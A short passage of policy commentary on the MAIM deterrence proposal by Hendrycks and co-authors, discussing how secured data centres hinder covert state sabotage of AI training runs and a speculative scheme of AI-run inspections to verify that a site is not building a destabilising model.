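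That reply works less well for covert sabotage, which MAIM's supporters would prefer to a missile strike. Strict guarding, background checks and isolated networks help against criminals, but they also block covert sabotage by a rival government. A government that could no longer use an insider or a hacker to interfere with a training run might have to choose between accepting the project and bombing it.

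Hendrycks and his co-authors propose inspections to reduce that danger. AI systems could examine a site's code and commands and report only whether it was building a destabilising model, which would keep company secrets private. They call the idea speculative. If it worked, an owner could bury a data centre that served hospitals and banks and still show rivals that they had no reason to attack it. Inspectors would need access from the start of construction, because rivals would otherwise have to guess what the excavation was for.
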